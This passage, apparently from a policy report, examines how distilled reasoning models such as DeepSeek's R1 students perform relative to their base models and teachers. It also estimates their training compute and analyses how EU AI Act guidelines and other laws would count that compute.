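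Other researchers have used much smaller datasets. The s1 project assembled 1,000 difficult and varied mathematics problems, and the LIMO project also used a small, hand-picked set. Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, had QwQ-32B answer the s1 questions and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results. The fine-tuned model scored 67.5 percent on AIME 2024, up from 17.5, and 61.0 percent on AIME 2025, up from 10. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 65.6 and 53.5 percent on the same tests. Wu and colleagues report that training a 32B model on 1,000 examples took about nine hours on a single machine with eight chips.

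A thousand examples can't contain much new mathematics. More likely, the base model already knew most of what it needed and learned from the examples to work through problems at length, with checks and second attempts. It could solve 81 percent of MATH-500 before this training, which supports that explanation. The seven-billion-parameter model in the OpenThoughts experiments kept improving with more data, perhaps because a smaller base model has less existing ability to bring out. This is a guess, because the two studies used different students and different tests.

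Wu and colleagues claim leading scores for a 32B model with only about 800 examples, but they started from DeepSeek's 32B student, which had already trained on 800,000. The added examples raised its AIME 2025 score from 53.5 to 77.3 percent. To build this set, the group cut the 1,000 problems to 237 that were hard for the student and added several dissimilar solutions to each. The score was about 4 points higher than with all 1,000 problems, a difference of little more than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

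### How far the base model limits the student

All six DeepSeek students trained on the same examples, so the differences between them reflect their base models. Between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the Qwen students' scores rise from 28.9 to 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 and from 33.8 to 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond. Size explains only part of the differences, since the Llama student with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than the 32B Qwen student on AIME and only slightly better on GPQA. That probably reflects what each company put into pretraining.

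A model's scores before distillation are a poor guide to its scores afterwards. Wu and colleagues trained Phi-4, Microsoft's open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 QwQ-32B answers. Before training, Phi-4 scored 17.9 percent on AIME 2024 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 17.5 percent, and Phi-4 was also slightly ahead on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. After training, Phi-4 reached 50.6 percent on AIME 2024, while the Qwen model reached 67.5 percent, about 17 points higher.

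Traces seem to help very little where the base model lacks the facts. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions in many specialised fields. On its multiple-choice part, the plain Qwen chat model scored 12.7 percent, and the eight reasoning models that Guha and colleagues compared with it scored between 2.1 and 12.4 percent. These scores are so low that luck and guessing play a large part, and a larger student might know more. Still, the same training that raised the AIME 2025 score more than sixfold slightly lowered the score on this exam.

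### Whether gains stay within the subjects of the training data

The OpenThoughts experiments allow a direct test of the view that distilled students improve only at the kinds of task in their training examples. At an early stage, Guha and colleagues trained each student on 31,600 examples from a single subject, with R1 as the teacher, and tested it on all three subjects. The first row gives the untrained base model's averages, calculated from its individual scores.

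| Training questions | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Code (short-program puzzles) | 25.3 | 50.9 | 40.7 |
| Code (programming contests) | 27.5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| Physics (online forum) | 11.9 | 50.9 | 43.2 |
| Organic chemistry (textbooks) | 8.4 | 52.1 | 45.3 |

Distilled students also improve in subjects outside their training data. Training on mathematics alone raised the science average by 16 points, slightly more than training on organic chemistry did, and training on code raised it by 11. Some of this transfer is between related skills, because the science average combines GPQA Diamond with JEEBench, a set of problems from India's engineering entrance examination that includes mathematics. Mathematics scores rose most after mathematics training.

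However, students trained on mathematics, physics or chemistry became worse at programming than the model they started from, and the chemistry student lost half its score. Programming tests accept only complete programs that run correctly, and a student recently trained on thousands of worked calculations may become less likely to write one. Guha and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

Wu and colleagues found better results with DeepSeek's 32B student. Further training on either mathematics or code improved it at both, and a mixture of about 400 examples from each worked best. The student had already seen hundreds of thousands of examples in both subjects, so training on one was less likely to weaken it at the other. Wu and colleagues also warn that larger distillation sets often weaken a model in subjects the sets don't cover, and give this as a reason to keep them small.

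DeepSeek's own Llama students gained nearly 19 points on GPQA Diamond, probably by applying general reasoning habits to scientific knowledge already in their base models. A reviewer who looks only at the subjects in a distillation dataset can therefore miss gains in others. A large gain in mathematics also doesn't guarantee one in factual knowledge, as results on Humanity's Last Exam show.

### When a better teacher stops helping

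It seems natural that a stronger teacher should always produce a stronger student. The experiments behind *Distillation Scaling Laws* contradict this. Researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, with the students learning from soft labels. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 percent:

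L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · [A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β]^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their data. The formula does not include the teacher's size because small and large teachers with the same loss produced equally good students.

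The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more data. With unlimited parameters and data it is zero, and the student's loss equals the teacher's. For any real student, a better teacher has a lower L_T, which reduces the first term but also makes L_T^(−c₀) larger, which increases the second. The middle bracket adjusts how steeply the second term changes, depending on how the teacher's ability compares with the student's.

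A simplified version with invented constants shows what happens. Suppose L_S = L_T + k / L_T², where k is 4 for a small student and 1 for a larger one:

| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.44 | 3.11 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 1.94 |

When the teacher's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the larger student still benefits but the small one gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the Apple experiments, the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities grew as the teacher improved, which suggests that better teachers were harder for the student to copy. The formula also implies that the ideal teacher becomes stronger as the student grows, and the researchers found this in their data. In some runs the student ended with a lower loss than its teacher.

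These results concern students that learn to predict English web pages from scratch. The formula does not apply directly to a student that fine-tunes on reasoning traces, because that student starts from a finished base model and sees only text, but there too the stronger model can be the worse teacher. Guha and colleagues found that R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, yet students of QwQ-32B averaged 1.9 points higher than students of R1 after code training and 2.6 higher after mathematics training. The gap between teachers can be far larger, as when students that learned code from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.5 percent on the code benchmarks, compared with 29.5 percent for students of QwQ-32B.

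Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 32B student separately on 1,000 answers from each of four teachers. The strongest teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 81.5 percent on AIME 2025, and its student scored 68.8 percent. QwQ-32B scored only 67.3 percent, but its student scored 73.2 percent. Wu and colleagues call QwQ-32B a consistently better teacher than R1, but their figures include exceptions. For example, Phi-4 scored 62.5 percent on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond when taught by R1 and 58.6 percent when taught by QwQ-32B.

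The capacity gap is only one possible reason. Students of QwQ-32B write longer answers, averaging about 14,100 tokens on AIME 2024 against 11,300 for students of R1, and longer reasoning often helps on that test. QwQ-32B also belongs to the same model family as most of these students, so they may learn its style more easily. R1 almost certainly took far more compute to train than QwQ-32B, so a rule based on teacher compute would rank R1's students higher, but QwQ-32B's students score higher on most of the benchmarks.

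### How far small open models trail the frontier

At four bits per weight, a common compressed format, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. It then fits on a single high-end graphics card of the kind sold to gamers, with some room left for the text it is working on. Epoch AI's page compares DeepSeek's 32B student with closed models that companies released shortly before it:

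| Benchmark | 32B student (January 2025) | OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 56 | 73 | 8 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64 | 77 | 55 | 96 |
| LiveBench (broad mixture) | 46 | 76 | 59 | 82 |
| BALROG (games) | 20 | no score | 33 | 68 |

The lag depends heavily on the subject. In mathematics the student was 17 points behind OpenAI's best reasoning model, which was one month older, and 48 points ahead of an Anthropic model that was three months older. It was 13 points behind that same Anthropic model both on LiveBench, which also tests language, data analysis and instruction following, and on the games in BALROG, where a model has to act over many steps. A regulator would place the student close to the frontier of its day based on its mathematics, but at least a few months further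 back based on LiveBench.

In the last column, the student trails the strongest models released since by 32 to 48 points. That gap overstates how far behind today's small models are, because better training data has improved small students too. OpenThinker3, with 7 billion parameters, solved 53.3 percent of AIME 2025, almost exactly what Wu and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's 32B student. Both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. At four bits per weight, OpenThinker3 needs less than 4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop.

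## Counting the operations behind a distilled model

The operations behind a distilled model come from pretraining the base model, training the teacher, generating the traces and fine-tuning the final model. Developers rarely publish a total for any of these, so outsiders have to estimate them from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips used and the hours the training took.

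### Two ways to estimate training compute

The parameter-based estimate starts from the model's design. To process one token, a model multiplies a number by each of its parameters and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. Engineers call this a forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four more per parameter. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, this gives

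training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

compute for writing text ≈ 2 × N × D

A model that only generates text needs no backward pass. The second formula also covers a teacher that processes existing text to produce soft labels. If training repeats the data, D includes the tokens each time.

N is the number of active parameters, which in some models is a small part of the total. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Using the larger number in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP for its pretraining, six times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The correct figure is 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold.

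The formula leaves out some operations, mainly in the part of the model that relates distant tokens to each other, where the number of operations grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared it with a more detailed calculation for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference they put at about 6 percent.

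The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in 55 days. Epoch AI assumes that each chip could perform 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second on the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used, so at full speed they would have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in total. The parameter-based figure for V3 implies that the chips reached around 23 percent of their peak speed. This share, called utilisation, is in the normal range for large training runs. This makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Epoch AI derived the utilisation from the figure itself.

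For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. In the average case, the mean is within 20 percent of each figure. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10^24-operation model from a 10^25-operation model, but not to determine which side of a threshold a model is on when it is close to it.

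The hardware method is easier for outsiders to check, but it lumps together everything the chips did and requires records of the chips. A developer who buys traces from a closed model has no such records for the teacher. The parameter method can separate pretraining from fine-tuning and trace writing, but companies often keep N and D secret.

### The 70-billion-parameter Llama student, line by line

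DeepSeek's largest distilled model is the best test of these methods because its total operation count comes closest to a legal threshold. DeepSeek published most of the figures needed for the count, and Meta published enough about the base model to fill in the rest.

The base model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Wani and colleagues give 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models, so pretraining the base model took 6 × 70 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 6.55 × 10^24 FLOP. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that Llama 3 70B and its later versions took around twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

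The teacher's pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP.

The operations in its reinforcement learning are harder to count, because the number of tokens is unknown. *DeepSeek-R1* lists chip-hours on the H800: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning datasets. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, lower than for pretraining, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses them less fully. At that utilisation, the 142,000 hours for R1-Zero and R1 come to between 2.5 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The sum below uses 10 percent, or 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

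A count of tokens supports this range. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, each token takes about ten operations per active parameter: two when the model writes it, two when a reference copy of the model processes it, and six when the model trains on it. The reference copy is used to keep the model from changing too fast. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, which DeepSeek capped at 32,768 tokens each for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every attempt had reached the cap, the run would have taken 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimate from chip-hours for R1-Zero alone is 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

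DeepSeek's published hours suggest that 1 to 3 percent of R1's compute came after pretraining, which contradicts the estimate of about 20 percent that Erben and colleagues cite. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, the share would be 13 percent. But the published hours may leave out failed runs, and they exclude DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on older chips with a smaller model.

Writing the traces took very little computation. The finished dataset has about 4.31 billion tokens, so a teacher with 37 billion active parameters needed 2 × 37 billion × 4.31 billion, or 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, to write them. Fine-tuning the student on the same tokens took 6 × 70 billion × 4.31 billion, or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, per pass through the data. DeepSeek reports two or three passes, and three take 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. At the 38 percent utilisation that Wani and colleagues assume for an Nvidia H100, three passes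 would take about 4,000 chip-hours, or three weeks on one eight-chip machine.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the Llama base | 6 × 70 billion × 15.6 trillion | 6.55 × 10^24 | 66% |
| Pretraining the teacher | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.29 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Training the teacher to reason | 142,000 chip-hours at 10% utilisation | 5.1 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
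| Writing the traces that DeepSeek kept | 2 × 37 billion × 4.31 billion | 3.2 × 10^20 | 0.003% |
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 70 billion × 4.31 billion × 3 passes | 5.4 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
| Sum | | 9.89 × 10^24 | 100% |

The last two steps, which make up the distillation, account for less than a thousandth of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from pretraining two models that existed before DeepSeek made the student.

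The sum is 1 percent below 10^25. The teacher's reinforcement learning would push it over only if the chips had run at more than 31 percent utilisation, well above Epoch AI's range. Small changes to the two large items matter more:

| Change to the sum | New total, in 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.89 |
| 15 trillion pretraining tokens for Llama instead of 15.6 trillion | 9.64 |
| 1 percent more for Meta's instruction training of the base | 9.96 |
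| 3.4 × 10^24 for V3's pretraining, as in Wani and colleagues' table | 10.01 |
| 6 percent more for long texts in Llama's pretraining | 10.29 |
| 20 percent of the teacher's compute after pretraining | 10.66 |
| Geometric mean of both methods for the Llama base | 11.26 |
| Hardware-based estimate alone for the Llama base | 12.92 |

The last two rows use the 7.0 million H100 hours that Wani and colleagues list for Llama 3.3 70B. At 38 percent utilisation, those hours come to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly enough to reach the threshold without counting the teacher. The hours could include restarts and later training stages, and a utilisation of 26 percent would make the two methods agree. Meta could settle the question from its own records. Published figures alone support only a rough estimate of 10^25 FLOP for the student and teacher together, give or take a few times 10^24.

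### The 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students

The same arithmetic works for the Qwen students, although the pretraining token count is less well sourced. A blog post, *The EU Is Trying to Regulate AI*, calculates the compute of the 1.5B student and gives 18 trillion pretraining tokens for its base model without naming a source. Applying that number to both sizes gives 1.62 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller base model and 3.46 × 10^24 for the larger. These figures leave out the 1.5B base model's extra training in mathematics.

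The next table compares three ways of counting operations with three thresholds. The EU uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose and 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they expect the current one to capture too many models.

| Student | What the count includes | FLOP | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
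|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Fine-tuning and traces | 4.4 × 10^20 | below | below | below |
| Qwen 1.5B | The same plus base model | 1.62 × 10^23 | above | below | below |
| Qwen 1.5B | The same plus teacher's training | 3.50 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| Qwen 32B | Fine-tuning and traces | 2.8 × 10^21 | below | below | below |
| Qwen 32B | The same plus base model | 3.46 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
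| Qwen 32B | The same plus teacher's training | 6.79 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| Llama 70B | Fine-tuning and traces | 5.8 × 10^21 | below | below | below |
| Llama 70B | The same plus base model | 6.56 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| Llama 70B | The same plus teacher's training | 9.89 × 10^24 | above | too close to call | below |

The teacher adds the same 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP to every student, which multiplies the 1.5B student's count by more than twenty but raises the Llama student's by only half. On these figures, a Qwen student would need about 62 billion parameters for its base and the teacher together to reach 10^25 FLOP. The 32B student has about half that many parameters and falls well below the threshold, though it scored higher than the Llama student on AIME 2024.

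With three passes through the data, writing the traces takes more compute than training on them if the student has fewer than about 4 billion parameters. For the 1.5B student, writing the traces took the teacher almost three times as much compute as fine-tuning the student on them, which would take an eight-chip machine about 11 hours.

### Rejected samples, experiments and reused data

The figure for the traces covers only the answers that DeepSeek kept. The company did not publish how many it discarded, but the 5,000 chip-hours it used to create the datasets allow a rough estimate of the total computation. At 5 to 20 percent utilisation, the total is between 8.9 × 10^20 and 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or three to eleven times what the kept traces required. Some of that computation was used to run DeepSeek-V3, which judged and rewrote answers.

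The highest of these figures is less than a two-thousandth of 10^25, so rejected samples hardly affect any total that includes a pretrained model. The traces would have taken 10^24 FLOP only if DeepSeek's teacher had written more than 3,000 answers for each one kept. Rejected samples would matter much more under a rule that counted only the student's fine-tuning and data. For the 1.5B student, the highest figure is about thirty times the fine-tuning compute.

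Other training methods use far more compute to generate data than to train on it. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it. If a teacher model searched this extensively for every trace, generating the data could take more compute than pretraining the student.

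Including experiments would change the count much more. Companies test ideas, run small trials and abandon some large runs before they train the model they release. According to Epoch AI, final runs make up only a minority of spending on research compute. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI compared disclosed compute spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about three months later. The comparison is rough because the companies disclosed spending for different periods and Epoch AI had to assume prices and utilisation.

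If Meta and DeepSeek followed the same pattern, adding their experiments would at least double the sum for the Llama student and take it well past 10^25. But an experiment usually informs several later models, so any division of its operations among them would be arbitrary. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the final run for a similar reason. They regard discarded runs as adding to general knowledge in the field, much as published research does.

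A similar difficulty arises when one dataset trains many students. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples for R1 and all six students. If regulators added the teacher's full compute to each student's total, they would count the same 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP six times. If they divided it equally among R1 and the students, each share would be about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Llama student's total would fall to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

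Other groups then built on R1's outputs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes several datasets of mathematics and coding problems with checked reasoning traces from R1, and shows how some of them depend on others. A developer who downloads such a dataset uses no compute to generate it. To estimate how much compute was used, the developer would need to know which model wrote each trace, how many parameters that model used and how many attempts were discarded. *The EU Is Trying to Regulate AI* asks whether someone who only downloads the 800,000 examples should count the compute used to generate them, and finds the draft EU guidelines unclear on this point.

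Trace length is another source of error. The blog post's figure for fine-tuning the 1.5B student implies about 1,000 tokens per example, and Wani and colleagues assume 750, but the true average is 5,355. Estimating tokens from the number of examples can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of five or seven, though for the larger students this changes only the smallest items in the sum.

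### Distillation compared with training from scratch

Wani and colleagues estimate that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 622 hours on one H100 chip, while training a model of that size from scratch takes about 1.26 million hours, over 2,000 times as many. The distilled model is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made with an updated version of R1 as the teacher. The model trained from scratch is Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens.

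Wani and colleagues arrive at 622 hours in two steps. A teacher with 685 billion parameters writes 600 million tokens, which takes 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the student trains on them once, which takes 2.9 × 10^19. The first figure is too high because the teacher uses only about 37 billion parameters per token. The second is too low because the dataset would have 4.31 billion tokens if it resembles the original one, and three passes are more realistic than one. With these corrections the total is 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 690 hours. The two errors nearly cancel in the total, but Wani and colleagues attribute 97 percent of the compute to the teacher, while on the corrected figures the student's training takes two thirds.

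The larger omission is the base model. DeepSeek began its 690 hours of distillation with the pretrained Qwen3-8B base, so the 1.26 million hours Alibaba used also went into the distilled model. The comparison therefore measures the extra compute needed by a developer who can already download both a base model and a teacher. Distillation adds about 0.05 percent to Alibaba's total.

The 622-hour estimate also leaves out rejected answers. DeepSeek spent 5,000 chip-hours making its original data, eight times that estimate. Including that figure and the corrected fine-tuning figure brings the distilled model's total closer to 5,500 hours and lowers the ratio of training from scratch to distillation from about 2,000 to about 230. At the $2 an hour that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes, distillation costs $11,000 and training from scratch costs $2.5 million.

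Distillation saves no computation if the developer must also train the base model and the teacher. The base model took 1.26 million hours, DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 2.5 million according to Wani and colleagues' table, and R1's further training took 147,000. The total is about 3.9 million hours, three times what it took to train Qwen3-8B alone.

A developer with a base model but no teacher can run reinforcement learning directly on the base model. DeepSeek did this with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, and the result was weaker than the distilled model. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, about the length of the distillation traces, the run took at least 8 × 10^21 FLOP, about three times as much as writing the traces and fine-tuning the student. The average length is a guess, and longer attempts would widen the gap in proportion.

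## How current laws count a distilled model

The European Union, California and New York all leave out the teacher's training when they count the computation behind a distilled model. Including it would bring DeepSeek's largest student to roughly 10^25 FLOP. The three differ in how they treat the operations that produce the training data, and in how much computation a developer must do itself before it has any duties.

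### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The legal test is therefore about capability, and exceeding the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only rebuttable evidence of it.

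A distilled student is unlikely to meet this test, although a strong one could in theory, however little compute went into it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the standard moves with the frontier rather than staying at a fixed level of ability. DeepSeek's 32B student fell short because it trailed the best closed models of its day, and a dangerous student a year behind the frontier would fall short too.

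A developer also has little reason to report such a student. The Act requires notification within two weeks once a model meets, or will foreseeably meet, a condition that triggers the presumption. The Commission may add benchmarks to these conditions through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it does, the only triggers under the guidelines are two amounts of compute. If a student had high-impact capabilities but a low compute count, its developer would have the legal duties, but nobody would have to notify the Commission.

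The Commission's guidelines set out how it reads the Act and will enforce it. They don't bind developers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What the EU counts toward 10^25

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, extends this to activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". It doesn't mention teachers. An annex to the guidelines fills the gap. Its general rule is that developers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and it then deals with each part of a distilled model:

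- **Base model.** A developer that starts from existing weights includes the compute that went into training them.
- **Fine-tuning.** It counts, because it updates the model's parameters.
- **Private synthetic data.** The developer includes the operations the teacher used to write the data, even for answers it threw away. If the teacher wrote 100 samples and the developer kept the best 10, all 100 count.
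- **Public synthetic data.** The operations behind it need not count, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text.
- **Teacher's training.** It need not count. The same goes for the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

Under the annex, a developer can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but must count the compute the teacher used to generate training data unless that data is public.

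This gives 6.56 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's Llama student, about a third below the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, and adding 30 percent brings the student to only 8.5 × 10^24. R1, at 3.3 × 10^24, is also below the threshold. Both models stay below it even if the rejected answers are counted.

The annex also answers the question that *The EU Is Trying to Regulate AI* found unclear in the draft. A developer doesn't have to count the compute used to create reasoning traces it downloads from a public dataset, but it does for traces it buys from a closed model. It doesn't know the closed model's parameter count, so it may estimate it, but the Commission expects it to document its assumptions.

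The teacher's operations matter far more when a company distills with soft labels during pretraining. Suppose a company pretrains a student with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using soft labels for every token from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the teacher takes 2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the threshold. The annex does not name soft labels, but they are private data generated by a model, and running the teacher clearly contributes to what the student can do. The EU's count can therefore put a small student of this kind above the threshold. Students that learn from a few billion tokens of text, the cheaper and more common method, stay below it.

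The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. For this lower threshold, it uses a narrower count that covers only compute directly contributing to parameter updates. One unnamed model in the annex has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the same token count that the blog post gave for the base of DeepSeek's smallest student. The Commission estimates the annex model's compute at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so a model of this size and training is general-purpose under the rule of thumb. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model with less compute still qualifies if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

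### The one-third rule for modified models

The Act's duties fall on a model's provider, the person or organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free and the developer is outside the EU. But DeepSeek modified Llama and Qwen, which other companies developed, and a company that modifies someone else's model is not automatically the provider of the result.

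According to the guidelines, it becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. DeepSeek's students are nowhere near it:

| Student | Base model's training, FLOP | One third of that | DeepSeek's fine-tuning, FLOP | Fine-tuning as a share of the base |
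|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.62 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.07% |
| Qwen 32B | 3.46 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.07% |
| Llama 70B | 6.55 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 0.08% |

The share hardly changes with the size of the model, because the number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, leaving the ratio of tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned the student on 13 billion tokens, counting all three passes. It would have needed about 5.2 trillion to reach a third of Llama's training compute.

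The criterion therefore measures the wrong thing for distillation. The Commission's reason for it is that it expects modifications on this scale to change a model significantly, which may be true but doesn't rule out significant changes from smaller ones. DeepSeek's fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.5 to 70.0 percent on AIME 2024 with less than a thousandth of the base model's compute. This looks like a significant change in capabilities under the general test, but it falls far below the indicative criterion. The Commission could still apply the general test, since it promises to assess each case individually. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

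If a developer can neither find out nor estimate the base model's compute, a fixed threshold replaces the usual one of a third of that compute. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the base model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise. A developer fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would cross the lower threshold after about 79 billion tokens, or 18 passes through DeepSeek's dataset. A distiller can thus come under the Act sooner by building on a model whose maker does not disclose its compute.

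Taken literally, the rule also leaves a small gap just above the systemic-risk threshold. A company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.5 × 10^24 of its own training, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25. Because the company added less than a third of the base model's compute, it would not be the provider, and the Commission's instruction to providers to include the base model's compute would not apply to it.

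A modifier that passes the one-third mark has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy has to cover only the new data. But if the base model already carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

These rules apply to outsiders, and the guidelines are less clear about a company that distills its own model. They define a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, and treat everything the same company develops from that run as the same model. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. A small student made from a company's own teacher could therefore be a later stage of the teacher, with the teacher's duties. If the student had its own pretraining run, it could also be a separate model, and its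 count would then stay low because the teacher's training is excluded. The second reading seems more natural for a student that starts from separately trained weights, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

DeepSeek's distilled models also fall under a transition period, which gives providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The open-source exemption and designation

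A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. For a distilled model, that summary may be the only required document from which outsiders could learn that another model generated its training data.

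The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence that allows only research, or that requires an extra agreement above a certain number of monthly users, doesn't qualify. The licence may include narrow safety restrictions on high-risk uses if they are proportionate and don't discriminate. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, although it may sell optional support.

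The exemption ends when a model carries systemic risk. The provider must then also assess risks throughout the model's life, including after release.

Without the developer's cooperation, a student model below 10^25 can enter this group only if the Commission designates it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Designation can bring in a small, highly capable model without lowering the compute threshold for everyone, which is why Erben and colleagues think the threshold need not be perfect.

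The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation imposes duties on a provider, so if the company that distilled the student is not its provider under the one-third criterion, the Commission would have to set that criterion aside before designating the model.

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025 and to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market.

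### What the Joint Research Centre study would count

Erben and colleagues proposed a different way of counting in their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They would ask two questions about any computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. The reasoning is that producing data useful only to one model is part of training that model, while data that anyone could reuse is more like an ordinary dataset.

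They list distillation with soft labels among the processes that count. For a frozen teacher, one that doesn't change while the student learns, they would include the operations needed to run it but not those that trained it. They would include the training of both models only when the two train each other.

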